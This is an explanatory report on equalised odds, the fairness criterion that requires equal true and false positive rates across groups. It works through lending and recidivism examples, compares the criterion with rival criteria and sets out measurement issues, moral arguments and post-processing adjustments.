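# Equalised odds: equal error rates as a test of fairness in credit and criminal-justice scoring

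## What equalised odds requires

Equalised odds is a statistical test of fairness for systems that make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will reoffend. A system passes if people with the same outcome had the same chance of each decision, whatever their group. Among people who would repay, women must get loans as often as men, and the same must hold among people who would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (in American spelling, "equalized odds") and used credit scores as their main example. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the same condition for the scores that US courts use in decisions on bail, parole and, in some states, sentencing.

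### Scores, thresholds and outcomes

A lender scores applicants using features, which are recorded facts about each person such as income, debts and late payments. A formula, usually fitted to the records of past borrowers, combines them into a single score, and a higher score indicates a better chance of repayment. The lender then sets a threshold and lends only to applicants who score above it. The outcome comes later, and someone has to define it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give an example in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. In credit data that the US Federal Reserve published in 2007, a borrower counted as a bad payer after falling 90 days behind on at least one account, or after acquiring a public record item or a new collection agency account.

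Recidivism scores, which estimate the chance that someone will reoffend, work the same way. The features include age and earlier convictions, the threshold divides defendants into high and low risk, and the outcome is whether the records show a new offence within, say, two years.

A fairness test also needs a protected group, defined by race, sex, age or another category that has been a basis for unjustified treatment. Group membership may or may not be among the features. Equalised odds depends only on the decisions, the outcomes and the groups, so an outsider with those three columns of data can run the test without knowing the scoring formula.

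Comparing decisions with outcomes yields two kinds of correct decision and two kinds of error, whose names often cause confusion. Statisticians code one value of the outcome as 1 and call it "positive", whether or not it is desirable. In lending, the positive outcome is usually repayment, which is good for the person; in recidivism scoring it is reoffending, which is bad. The error that hurts the person is therefore usually called a false negative in lending but a false positive in recidivism scoring.

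| | Lending | Recidivism scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Positive outcome | Repays | Reoffends |
| Positive decision | Approved | Rated high risk |
| False positive | A defaulter gets a loan | A person who does not reoffend gets a high-risk rating |
| False negative | A repayer gets a refusal | A reoffender gets a low-risk rating |
| Error that harms the person scored | False negative | False positive |

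Morgenstern and Roth write in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation* (2021) that when a system hands out something good, such as a job, the people most harmed are the false negatives, who deserved it but did not get it. When the system hands out something bad, such as detention, the people most harmed are the false positives. However, which outcome counts as positive is only a convention, and some analysts of loan data code default as positive because they are looking for high-risk borrowers. Barocas and colleagues warn that this swaps the names of the two errors and often confuses readers. Readers therefore need to check which outcome is coded as positive before interpreting a claim about false positives.

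### An example with two groups

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. 800 applicants in group A would repay, as would 500 in group B. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive outcome, so the base rates are 80% for A and 50% for B. The lender approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in each group.

| Group A | Approved | Refused | Total |
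|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Would default | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Would default | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

These are called confusion tables, and equalised odds compares them row by row. The first row gives the true positive rate, which is the share of applicants approved among those who would repay. It is 80% in both groups (640 of 800 in group A and 400 of 500 in group B). The second row gives the false positive rate, the share approved among those who would default, which is 20% in both groups. Both rates are the same across the groups, so the lender satisfies equalised odds.

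The lender approves 68% of group A but only 50% of group B. Of the people it approves, 94.1% repay in group A (640 of 680) and 80% in group B (400 of 500). Someone who thinks groups should get loans equally often will object to the first difference, and someone who thinks an approval should mean the same risk in every group will object to the second. Equalised odds allows both differences, because it requires only that repayers be approved at the same rate in each group, and likewise defaulters.

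The example also specifies whether the refused applicants would have repaid. No real lender has this information, because lenders see repayment only from people who received a loan.

Both a perfect predictor and a lottery satisfy equalised odds. A lender with perfect foresight approves every repayer and no defaulter, so its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate the lottery case with a hypothetical bank whose older and younger mortgage applicants have base rates of 33% and 10%. In their first set of figures, the bank preselects 30% of the eventual repayers and 30% of the others in both age groups. The error rates are equal across the groups, but the selection carries no information about who will repay. Because a rule can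 satisfy the criterion and still predict badly, Hardt and colleagues look for the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy it.

### The formal definition

Y is the outcome, Ŷ (read "Y hat") is the prediction or decision, and G is the group. Hardt and colleagues define a predictor as satisfying equalised odds if Ŷ and G are independent conditional on Y. This means that among people with the same outcome, knowing someone's group doesn't help in guessing the prediction or decision. Among applicants who would repay, for example, the probability of approval must be the same in every group. Groups may still differ in their overall approval rates, as A and B do, but only to the extent that their outcomes differ.

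When outcome and decision each take two values, the definition comes down to two equations:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first line says that the two groups have equal true positive rates (both 80% in the example), and the second says that they have equal false positive rates (both 20%). A false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so the groups also have equal false negative rates. With three or more groups, the equations must hold for every pair.

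Scores need a slightly different form of the definition, because a score R can take many values and the lender may later move the threshold. Equalised odds now requires R and G to be independent conditional on Y. For each group, every possible threshold gives a false positive rate and a true positive rate. Plotting the first on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical traces the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. A threshold low enough to approve everyone gives the top right corner, and one high enough to approve nobody gives the bottom left. A score satisfies equalised odds exactly when each threshold puts every group at the same point, which makes the groups' curves identical. Applying the same threshold to every group then gives decisions that satisfy equalised odds too.

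For the curves to be identical, each threshold must put both groups at the same point. Suppose that group B's scores have the same spread as group A's, among both repayers and defaulters, but all lie 20 points lower. The two curves coincide when drawn, but group B needs a threshold of 40 to reach the point that group A reaches with a threshold of 60. A common threshold of 60 would therefore turn away more of B's repayers. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" and point out that a score with matching curves can still be biased by group. The lender in the example has shown only that the groups share one point, at 20% and 80%. That is enough for its present decisions, but it does not establish that the underlying score meets the criterion at other thresholds, or that the lender used the same threshold for both groups.

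### Weaker versions and rival criteria

Equal opportunity keeps only the first of the two equations, equal true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues introduced it for cases where the positive outcome is the advantaged one, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay must have the same chance of getting the loan in each group, but approval rates for people who would default can differ. Predictive equality keeps only the second equation, equal false positive rates. It suits recidivism scoring, where a false positive may keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended. A lender that approved 80% of repayers in both groups, but 20% of defaulters in group A and 40% in group B, would satisfy equal opportunity and violate both predictive equality and equalised odds.

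Three rival criteria compare other parts of the tables. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups, regardless of outcomes. Predictive parity requires that the same share of people who get the positive decision have the positive outcome in each group. Calibration across groups applies the same idea to every value of the score, so people with the same score must have the positive outcome equally often in every group. Some authors also require the score to be a correct probability, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay.

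| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Approved share of repayers | 80% | 80% | Holds |
| Predictive equality | Approved share of defaulters | 20% | 20% | Holds |
| Equalised odds | Both of the above | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | Holds |
| Demographic parity | Approved share of all applicants | 68% | 50% | Fails |
| Predictive parity | Repaying share of the approved | 94.1% | 80% | Fails |
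| Calibration across groups | Repaying share at each score, with the decision as a two-valued score | 94.1% if approved, 50% if refused | 80% if approved, 20% if refused | Fails |

The failures in the lower half follow from arithmetic, since equal error rates applied to unequal mixes of repayers and defaulters give unequal totals.

The last two rows, calibration and predictive parity, are different criteria. Calibration implies predictive parity when a score has only two values, but not always when it has more, as Chouldechova explains. Suppose that in both groups 90% of people with a score of 0.9 repay, as do 60% of people with a score of 0.6, and that a lender approves anyone above 0.5. If the approved members of one group are 300 people at 0.9 and 100 at 0.6, then 82.5% of them repay. If the other group has 100 at 0.9 and 300 at 0.6, the figure is 67.5%. The score is perfectly calibrated,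 but the decisions violate predictive parity because the threshold puts people with different scores in the same category. If a score satisfies equalised odds, so do decisions made by applying a common threshold to it, whereas calibration is not in general preserved. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) starts from this contrast.

Equalised odds also differs from equal accuracy. The lender decides correctly on 800 of 1,000 applicants in each group only because its two error rates happen to be equal. If it approved 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, equalised odds would still hold, but accuracy would be 88% in group A and 85% in group B. Equal accuracy also doesn't protect repayers in one group from being refused more often than repayers in the other. A lender could be equally accurate in both groups even if all its mistakes were refusals of repayers in one and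 approvals of defaulters in the other.

### One criterion under several names

Researchers on educational and employment testing debated fairness criteria like equalised odds in the 1960s and 1970s. Barocas and colleagues trace a relaxed form of it to a 1971 paper by Richard Darlington, and a discussion of equal true and false positive rates to a 1978 report by Mary Lewis. Computer scientists and statisticians rediscovered the criterion around 2016, several of them independently, and each gave it a name.

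Textbooks call equalised odds "separation" because the outcome lies between the group and the score in a diagram of the three variables. Chouldechova, like many later writers on recidivism, uses the term "error rate balance" and defines it at a given threshold. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), by Berk and colleagues, uses "conditional procedure accuracy equality", an equivalent term that emphasises correct decisions instead of errors.

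"Disparate mistreatment" covers more than violations of equalised odds. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, coined the term for any difference between groups in misclassification rates, including errors as a share of all decisions and errors as a share of the people approved or refused. Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, so a finding of disparate mistreatment may concern some other rate.

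The names of the weaker versions are easier to confuse. Course notes from the University of Toronto use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates in recidivism scoring, which this report calls "predictive equality". The notes follow the spirit of the original definition, because if "does not reoffend" is coded as the positive outcome, the former false positive rate becomes the false negative rate, and equalising it is equal opportunity in the sense of Hardt and colleagues. It is safest to describe any error-rate criterion by naming the people and the mistake, for instance "defendants who did not reoffend and received a high-risk rating".

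### Measuring how far a system falls short

Real systems almost never produce exactly equal rates, so auditors report a gap and often compare it with a tolerance, usually written ε. They use several measures of the gap, which can rank the same systems differently. Suppose the lender treats group A as before but now approves 70% of group B's repayers (350 of 500) and 24% of its defaulters (120 of 500). The true positive rates differ by 10 percentage points and the false positive rates by 4.

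| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | Larger of 10 and 4 | 10 points |
| Mean absolute difference | (10 + 4) / 2 | 7 points |
| Mean signed difference, B minus A | (−10 + 4) / 2 | −3 points |
| Smallest ratio | Smaller of 70/80 and 20/24 | 0.83 |

Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for auditing models, reports the largest difference by default and the mean difference on request. It can also report the ratio. A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. In the altered example, the difference is larger for repayers, but the ratio is further from 1 for defaulters, because their rates are low enough to make a gap of 4 points proportionally large. At false positive rates of 1% and 2%, the ratio would be 0.5 even though the difference would be only one percentage point.

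Averaging the two gaps loses information, and gaps with opposite signs can cancel out. Monitoring software from IBM includes a mean of the absolute gaps, while IBM's *Average odds difference metric* keeps the signs to show which group the gap favours. If the lender approved 70% of group B's repayers and 30% of its defaulters, the signed gaps would be −10 and +10 points and their mean would be zero, even though both approval rates differ between the groups. Reporting the two rates for each group, with the counts behind them, avoids this problem.

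The counts matter because the precision of a measured rate depends on the number of people with the relevant outcome, which can be far smaller than the group. In the altered example, the gap of 10 points is measured on 800 and 500 repayers, and a conventional 95% confidence interval around it runs from about 5 to 15 points. The gap of 4 points is measured on 200 and 500 defaulters, and its interval runs from about −3 to 11. The first gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the second could be.

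Error rates are especially uncertain for small groups. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an audit of fairness adjustments in vendor-supplied early warning systems, includes a category of people of unknown gender with only 42 members in the test data. The auditors estimated the uncertainty by bootstrap, recalculating each rate on 5,000 random resamples of the test data. A rough calculation shows why they singled out that group. If half of 42 applicants were repayers and the lender approved about 80% of them, the margin of error on that approval rate would be about 17 percentage points either way.

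Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside, arguing that the few numbers in the tables can be estimated very accurately when groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. That assumption fails for small groups, and in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the fixed tolerance with a statistical test. Their procedure uses a standard large-sample test when each relevant count is at least 30, and otherwise a Bayesian calculation that simulates the range of true rates compatible with the counts. They tried it mainly on demographic parity, with classifiers trained on census incomes and on data from COMPAS, a commercial recidivism score. For one small group in the COMPAS data, a fixed tolerance of 10 points signalled unfairness in roughly half of 20 random divisions of the data, but the test never gave enough evidence of it. For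 a large group in the census data, the fixed tolerance missed a small gap that was statistically clear.

Their calculations also give a minimum group size. If a system refuses 90% of all applicants, a group must have at least 35 members before the data can show that it fares worse than the rest, even if every member is refused. Comparing error rates requires larger groups, because each rate is calculated only from people who repaid or only from people who defaulted.

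Tests of this kind can show whether a gap exists, but not whether it is big enough to matter. In a file of ten million loans, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can be statistically significant, while among 21 repayers a test would miss a true gap of 15 points more often than not. An auditor who finds "no significant difference" for a small group has therefore learned very little about how the system treats that group.

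### More than two outcomes

Lenders sort applicants into several tiers and hospitals sort patients by urgency. The general definition already covers such cases, because conditional independence makes no mention of how many values a variable has. For outcomes with several classes it requires

P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, G = A) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, G = B)

for every true class j and every predicted class k. Each cell of the confusion table, taken as a share of its row, must match across groups. Two classes give two separate equations for each pair of groups, three classes give six, and five give twenty.

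*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weaker versions of equalised odds are harder to extend to three or more classes, where there is no single "true positive rate" for equal opportunity to equalise. The paper defines "diagonal equality", which requires the system to recognise members of each true class equally often in every group, and notes that other authors have called this condition equal opportunity or even equalised odds. It is weaker than equalised odds. Suppose a lender predicts whether borrowers will pay on time, pay late or default, and correctly identifies 80% of the punctual payers in both groups. It mistakes the remaining 20% for late payers in group A and for defaulters in group B. Diagonal equality holds for the punctual payers, although the mistakes in group B are far more serious.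 Equalising the rate of every type of mistake across groups restores full equalised odds, because the rates of correct and mistaken predictions for each true class add up to 100%.

Many auditors avoid the larger table by testing one class against all the rest. Grazioso and colleagues object that this merges different mistakes into one category and can hide the disparity just described. They instead report the largest gap between any two groups in any cell. A serious disparity will show up in this measure, but the measure is sensitive to noise. Five classes and six groups produce 375 comparisons, and the largest of 375 imprecise differences can be sizeable even when the true rates are equal.

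## The case for equal error rates

Supporters of equalised odds hold that a system should treat groups differently only to the extent that their outcomes differ, and that whoever makes the decisions should bear the consequences of being unable to predict those outcomes. Hardt and colleagues made both arguments when they proposed the criterion. Legal scholars, philosophers and economists have made moral arguments for it, though most of them concede that unequal error rates do not settle whether a system is unfair.

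### Room for a perfect predictor

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds to replace demographic parity, which rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. In the earlier example, with base rates of 80% and 50%, a lender with perfect foresight would have to refuse 300 repayers in group A, approve 300 defaulters in group B, or do some of each to equalise its approval rates. Hardt and colleagues think decisions that match the true outcomes "can hardly be considered discriminatory", and equalised odds always allows them.

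Demographic parity also permits careless treatment of one group. A lender could approve the most creditworthy half of group A and a random half of group B. This can happen without malice if the lender has few records on group B. Equalised odds forbids it, because random approval would refuse a larger share of repayers in group B than in group A, and approve a larger share of defaulters.

These points count only against demographic parity. A perfect predictor also satisfies calibration and predictive parity, so the case for preferring equalised odds to those two criteria must depend on what happens when predictions are wrong.

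### Who pays for uncertainty

Suppose a lender gains 1 unit from each borrower who repays and loses 3 from each who defaults, so it expects to profit only from people with more than a 75% chance of repaying. Group A has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 have a 90% chance of repaying and 400 have a 15% chance, which gives a base rate of 60%. Group B has only 100 applicants and the same base rate, but the lender's data on them are so poor that all 100 get the same score of 60%.

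With no fairness rule, the lender approves the 600 good risks in group A and refuses everyone in group B, including 60 people who would repay. Equal opportunity requires it to approve 90% of B's repayers, as it does in group A. It cannot tell who they are, so it approves 90% of group B at random and loses 54 units. Equalised odds also requires it to approve defaulters at the same rate in both groups. Because the lender can only choose at random in group B, it would have to choose no better than randomly in group A too. Lending at random loses money, so it stops lending.

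| Rule | A's repayers approved | B's repayers approved | Profit | Gain from data on B as good as on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0% | 360 | 36 |
| Equal opportunity | 90% | 90% | 306 | 90 |
| Equalised odds | 0% | 0% | 0 | 396 |

The last column illustrates the incentive Hardt and colleagues have in mind. Without a rule, a lender may not find it worthwhile to pay for better data on a small group. Under equal opportunity, the lender bears a loss when it predicts a group poorly. Under equalised odds the loss is far larger, because it no longer shrinks with the size of that group. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker, because a company can invest in better prediction and the people it scores cannot.

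The example is extreme, but it also shows a weakness of equalised odds. Until the lender improves its data, the rule does nothing for B's repayers and takes loans away from A's, who then bear part of the burden of the poor data. Hardt and colleagues themselves recommend adjusting an existing score only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

Sometimes no better data exist. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, describes a hypothetical case in which most defaults follow unexpected job losses and one group holds more precarious jobs. If nobody can predict layoffs at the time of the application, spending more on data will not close the gap in error rates. The chapter suggests that when large gaps persist for such reasons, an institution should ask whether to base these decisions on predictions at all.

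### Equal risk of a wrong decision

The central moral argument is that people who are alike in the outcome being predicted should face the same risk of a mistake. Two borrowers who would both repay have equal claims on a loan. If a lender is more likely to refuse one of them because of how other members of that borrower's group behave, the borrower has grounds for complaint.

McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, describes the wrong as stereotyping, which hurts people who are untypical of their group. A model can reproduce the difference between two groups almost exactly and still put a heavier burden on the members of one group who do not reoffend. McNamara fitted a standard statistical model to data on 7,214 offences in Broward County, Florida, and tested it on cases held back from the fitting. The model predicted that 55%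 of African-American defendants would reoffend, and 54% did. For everyone else, it predicted 41%, and 40% did. Yet among people who did not reoffend, the average predicted chance of reoffending was 48% for African-Americans and 36% for others.

*Relative notions of fairness* gives this argument more weight for one kind of error than the other. Jailing someone who would not have reoffended wrongs that person and harms their family and community. Releasing someone who does reoffend endangers the public, but that danger depends on the total number of such mistakes, not on how they are split between groups. If this is right, the argument supports predictive equality in criminal justice and equal opportunity in lending better than it supports full equalised odds.

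Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguishes what an official believes about a person with a given score from what the official then does. Predictive parity concerns the belief, but fairness mostly concerns the action, which also depends on how bad each mistake would be. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Airport security staff make the opposite trade-off, searching many harmless travellers to avoid missing one terrorist. If juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a probability of guilt to convict black ones, the unequal treatment would be obvious. Hellman argues that applying Blackstone's ratio to only one race would be another form of the same wrong.

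An invented exam illustrates the difference. Of the students who get an A, 75% of the women and 76% of the men are well prepared, so an A means nearly the same for both sexes. C grades are also about equally reliable for both. But 6 of the 66 well-prepared women get a C, compared with 22 of the 38 well-prepared men.

Hellman's proposed measure, "error ratio parity", compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. It is weaker than equalised odds. Rates of 10% and 20% in one group and 20% and 40% in another have the same ratio, although both error rates are twice as high in the second group. Blackstone's ratio is also between numbers of people, not rates. The lender in the earlier example satisfied equalised odds, but it wrongly approved 40 people and wrongly refused 160 in group A, compared with 100 and 100 in group B. The appeal to Blackstone therefore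 supports equalised odds only loosely.

A larger problem, which Hellman also concedes, is that error rates pool people with strong and weak evidence against them. A group with more high-risk members will therefore usually have more false positives, even if officials apply the same standard to everyone. This makes unequal ratios grounds for suspicion, particularly when the group has suffered past mistreatment. The data may be wrong, for instance because arrests reflect policing as well as crime, or they may be accurate but carry an old injustice forward, which Hellman calls "compounding injustice". For example, a parole board that counts childhood abuse as a risk factor may predict correctly, but it treats people worse because someone has already wronged them.

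The legal scholar Aziz Huq would instead weigh all the harms and benefits to a minority group, including protection from crime. Hellman replies that benefits to other members of the group cannot make up for unfairness to the people the system scored. In the exam example, unprepared men who never sat the test might face less competition for jobs if prepared men got poor grades, but the grading would still be unfair to the prepared men.

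### The link to equality of opportunity

Equal error rates resemble an older philosophical ideal, equality of opportunity. John Rawls held that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their background. Economists express this by separating "effort", which covers everything society may hold a person accountable for, from "circumstance", which covers everything it may not. A policy provides equal opportunity if people at the same level of effort face the same distribution of benefits, whatever their circumstances.

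Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, proved that equalised odds is a special case of this condition. They treat the predictive system as the policy and the group as the circumstance, and assume that the decision Ŷ measures what a person receives and the outcome Y measures what the person deserves. The person's advantage is then Ŷ − Y, which is −1 for a repayer refused a loan, +1 for a defaulter given one, and zero for anyone who gets a correct decision. Among people with the same Y, this advantage has the same distribution in every group exactly when the groups have equal true and false positive rates.

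The argument depends on its assumption about what people deserve. If everyone is equally deserving, the same proof yields demographic parity. If people deserve what their predicted risk implies, and the outcome is what they receive, a related theory, luck egalitarianism, yields predictive parity. Heidari and colleagues give drink-driving as a case where risk seems the better measure, since the law holds all drunk drivers accountable and luck largely decides which of them crash. A careful borrower who defaults after losing a job could also object that Y partly reflects luck. Recorded outcomes may also reflect past injustice, so Heidari and colleagues would accept equalised odds as a measure of fairness only after someone has examined the assumption about what people deserve in the particular setting.

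A loan may also harm someone who cannot repay it, as Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) assume in the lending example in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*. An approved defaulter would then suffer a loss instead of gaining an advantage of +1. The proof still holds if a wrong approval does equal harm in both groups, but not if defaulting is much worse for people in one group, perhaps because they have less saved.

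*Relative notions of fairness* links equal error rates to a "middle view" of equality of opportunity. On the narrow view, institutions should treat people alike if they are alike now. On the broad view, society should give people of equal ability and ambition the same chances throughout life. On the middle view, an institution should discount some of the differences that past injustice has produced, and bear the burden of doing so. A university might, for example, judge applicants' grades in light of the schools they attended. A high rate of wrongful refusals in a disadvantaged group suggests that the institution is adding to the disadvantage. According to the chapter, the link is loose, and error rate parity is the hardest of the main statistical criteria to connect rigorously to any moral notion.

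### Narrower gaps between groups

Equalised odds also has a consequence for people who care about unequal approval rates. McNamara proved that under equalised odds

gap in positive decisions = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The proof takes two steps. If a group's base rate is b, its rate of positive decisions is b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR, which equals FPR + b × (TPR − FPR). Subtracting one group's rate from the other's cancels the first term. In the original lending example, the base rates differ by 30 points and TPR − FPR is 0.6, so the approval rates differ by 18 points (68% against 50%).

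The gap in decisions is smaller than the gap in outcomes, but still present, when the base rates differ, the system makes some mistakes, and it approves people with the positive outcome more often than the others. Most real systems meet all three conditions. The result holds approximately when error rates are roughly equal. If the lender approves between 76% and 84% of repayers and between 19% and 21% of defaulters in each group, which is within 5% of its overall rates, the approval gap must lie between about 12 and 24 points. If the rates deviate by more than about 10%, the theorem no longer guarantees that the gap in decisions is smaller than the gap in outcomes.

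Under equalised odds, the gap between groups is narrower in the predictions than in the outcomes only because the predictor makes mistakes. The gap would remain in full with a perfect predictor and disappear with random predictions. In McNamara's recidivism model, the average prediction was 55.7% for people who reoffended and 41.4% for those who did not. If those averages held in each of two groups whose reoffending rates differed by 14 points, their average predictions would differ by only about 2 points. Equalised odds therefore narrows gaps most where prediction is worst, and the better data that Hardt and colleagues hope to encourage would widen them again.

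### Two scenarios with the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the outcome, the group and the score or decision. Equalised odds, demographic parity and calibration are all oblivious. To show what such tests miss, they built two imaginary worlds with the same statistics. In both, the groups are the same size, and 88% of group A repay but only 12% of group B do.

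In one scenario, the lender has a record of each applicant's financial activity. The record averages +1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters in both groups, with the same random spread, so a score based on it alone satisfies equalised odds. The lender can predict better by also using each group's base rate of repayment. The most accurate score adds 1 point for members of group A and subtracts 1 for members of group B, which looks like profiling. A lender without data on group membership could get the same result from a stand-in, such as the language applicants speak at home.

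In the other world, the lender knows only each applicant's wealth, and the chance of repaying depends only on wealth. Group A is richer. The most accurate score is wealth itself, so two equally wealthy people get the same score whatever their group. This looks much less like discrimination. To satisfy equalised odds, the lender would have to subtract a point from everyone in group A and add one for everyone in group B.

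Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the most accurate score has the same distribution in both worlds:

| | Average score of repayers | Average score of defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 0 |
| Group B | 0 | −2 |

With a threshold of zero, both lenders approve 98% of A's repayers but only 50% of B's, and 50% of A's defaulters but only 2% of B's. At any given score, the chance of repaying is the same for both groups and in both worlds, so the score is calibrated across groups in each world. Any oblivious test must produce the same result for the profiling lender and the wealth-based lender.

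An investigator who can see the features still has to know what they mean and what causes what. Wealth in one world has the same statistics as the sum of the financial record and the group adjustment in the other, so a dataset with all three columns would fit both accounts.

Hardt and colleagues accept that in the wealth-based world their criterion amounts to a kind of affirmative action. They defend it because the score correlates more strongly with group than repayment does (0.83 against 0.76 in their construction). The difference arises because wealth predicts repayment imperfectly, and they think the lender should bear the cost of that imperfection. This argument will not persuade someone who believes that equally wealthy applicants deserve equal treatment, and statistics cannot settle the disagreement.

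### A way to find concerns

For these reasons, Hardt and colleagues present equalised odds as a way of "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness". A violation does not prove that a system is unfair, as the wealth-based lender illustrates, nor does satisfying the criterion prove that it is fair. An investigator can use either result to decide where to look next, but then needs knowledge of the field, including whether the recorded outcome is reliable.

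Some unfair practices do not change the error rates. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that if a random half of one group decided not to apply for loans, the rates among the remaining applicants would stay the same. A bank could therefore discourage a minority from applying and still satisfy equalised odds.

Weerts and colleagues add that a measure may stop being useful once it becomes a target. An auditor can use error rates to find that a lender refuses too many people in one group who would have repaid. But if the lender then equalises the rates by refusing more such people in the other group, the measure improves without making anyone better off.

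## How a score is adjusted to meet the criterion

Hardt and colleagues proposed post-processing, in which the lender, without retraining its model, adds a final step that uses the existing score or decision together with the applicant's group. The lender needs past data on scores, groups and outcomes to set up this step, but only each new applicant's score and group to run it, so the method works even on a vendor's model with a secret formula.

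### Starting from yes-or-no decisions

This example uses the same two populations as the first, with 800 repayers and 200 defaulters in group A and 500 of each in group B, but the lender's predictor is now less accurate for B than for A. It approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group A, and 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in group B, so it makes 200 errors in A and 300 in B.

If the lender knows only what the predictor recommends, it has four simple policies for group A: follow the recommendation, reverse it, approve everyone or refuse everyone. Plotted as (false positive rate, true positive rate), these policies give the points (0.2, 0.8), (0.8, 0.2), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The lender can reach any point between them by choosing between policies at random, so the reachable points fill a four-sided polygon. Group B's polygon has corners at (0.3, 0.7), (0.7, 0.3), (1, 1) and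 (0, 0), and it lies inside A's. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in both polygons.

Finding the cheapest such point is a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the cost and the constraints are all linear:

minimise E[ℓ(Ỹ, Y)]

subject to γ_A(Ỹ) ∈ P_A, γ_B(Ỹ) ∈ P_B and γ_A(Ỹ) = γ_B(Ỹ)

Ỹ is the adjusted decision and ℓ is the cost of each kind of mistake. γ_A is group A's pair of false and true positive rates, and P_A is its polygon. In the example, a₁ is the chance that the lender approves an A applicant whom the predictor approved, and a₀ is the chance that it approves one whom the predictor refused. The probabilities b₁ and b₀ do the same for group B. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the problem becomes

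minimise 1,300 × (1 − t) + 700 × f

subject to t = 0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀ = 0.7b₁ + 0.3b₀

and f = 0.2a₁ + 0.8a₀ = 0.3b₁ + 0.7b₀

with all four probabilities between 0 and 1. Here t and f are the shared true and false positive rates, and the two groups together contain 1,300 repayers and 700 defaulters. A linear programme always has a best solution at a corner of the feasible region, which in this case is B's polygon. Refusing everyone causes 1,300 errors, approving everyone causes 700, and the point (0.3, 0.7) causes 600. Reversing B's predictions would cause 1,400.

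The best common point is therefore group B's current point. Moving group A there requires a₁ = 5/6 and a₀ = 1/6, so the lender refuses at random one in six of the group A applicants it would have approved, and approves at random one in six of those it would have refused.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A's repayers approved | 640 of 800 | 560 of 800 |
| A's defaulters approved | 40 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
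| B's repayers approved | 350 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| B's defaulters approved | 150 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Total errors | 500 | 600 |

About 113 people in group A lose a loan in the draw, and about 107 of them would have repaid. The error rates are now equal, but nobody in group B is better off.

### Starting from a score

A score gives the lender more options, because each threshold puts a group at a different point on its ROC curve. The lender can also reach any point on the straight line between two of these points by choosing randomly between their thresholds. Suppose a threshold of 600 approves 90% of a group's repayers and 40% of its defaulters, while a threshold of 700 approves 60% and 10%. A lender that tosses a fair coin to choose the threshold for each applicant approves 75% of repayers and 25% of defaulters. The coin affects only people who score between 600 and 700, because everyone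 else either passes both thresholds or fails both.

For each group, the useful reachable points fill the area between the diagonal, where decisions are no better than chance, and the ROC curve, with straight lines bridging any dents in the curve. To equalise error rates, the lender needs a point that lies in this area for every group. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can share is therefore the one on the lowest bridged curve. If B's curve lies below A's throughout, the lender has to randomise A's decisions until they are as poor as B's. If the curves cross at a point that suits the lender, one fixed threshold per group is enough. If they cross somewhere else, which group's decisions are randomised depends on which side of the crossing the lender prefers.

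Equal opportunity is easier to meet than equalised odds because it requires only the true positive rates to be equal. When scores vary continuously, the lender can choose a target, such as approving 80% of the applicants who would repay, and find the threshold that meets it exactly in each group. The false positive rates may differ, so the lender needs only one threshold per group and no lottery. When a score takes only a few values, the lender may still have to draw lots among applicants with tied scores.

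A yes-or-no predictor is the extreme case of tied scores. In the worked example, the way to meet equal opportunity with the fewest errors is to keep group A's decisions unchanged and approve a random third of the B applicants the predictor refused. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 80%. In group B, 50 more repayers get loans, but so do about 117 more defaulters. Total errors come to about 567, compared with 600 under equalised odds.

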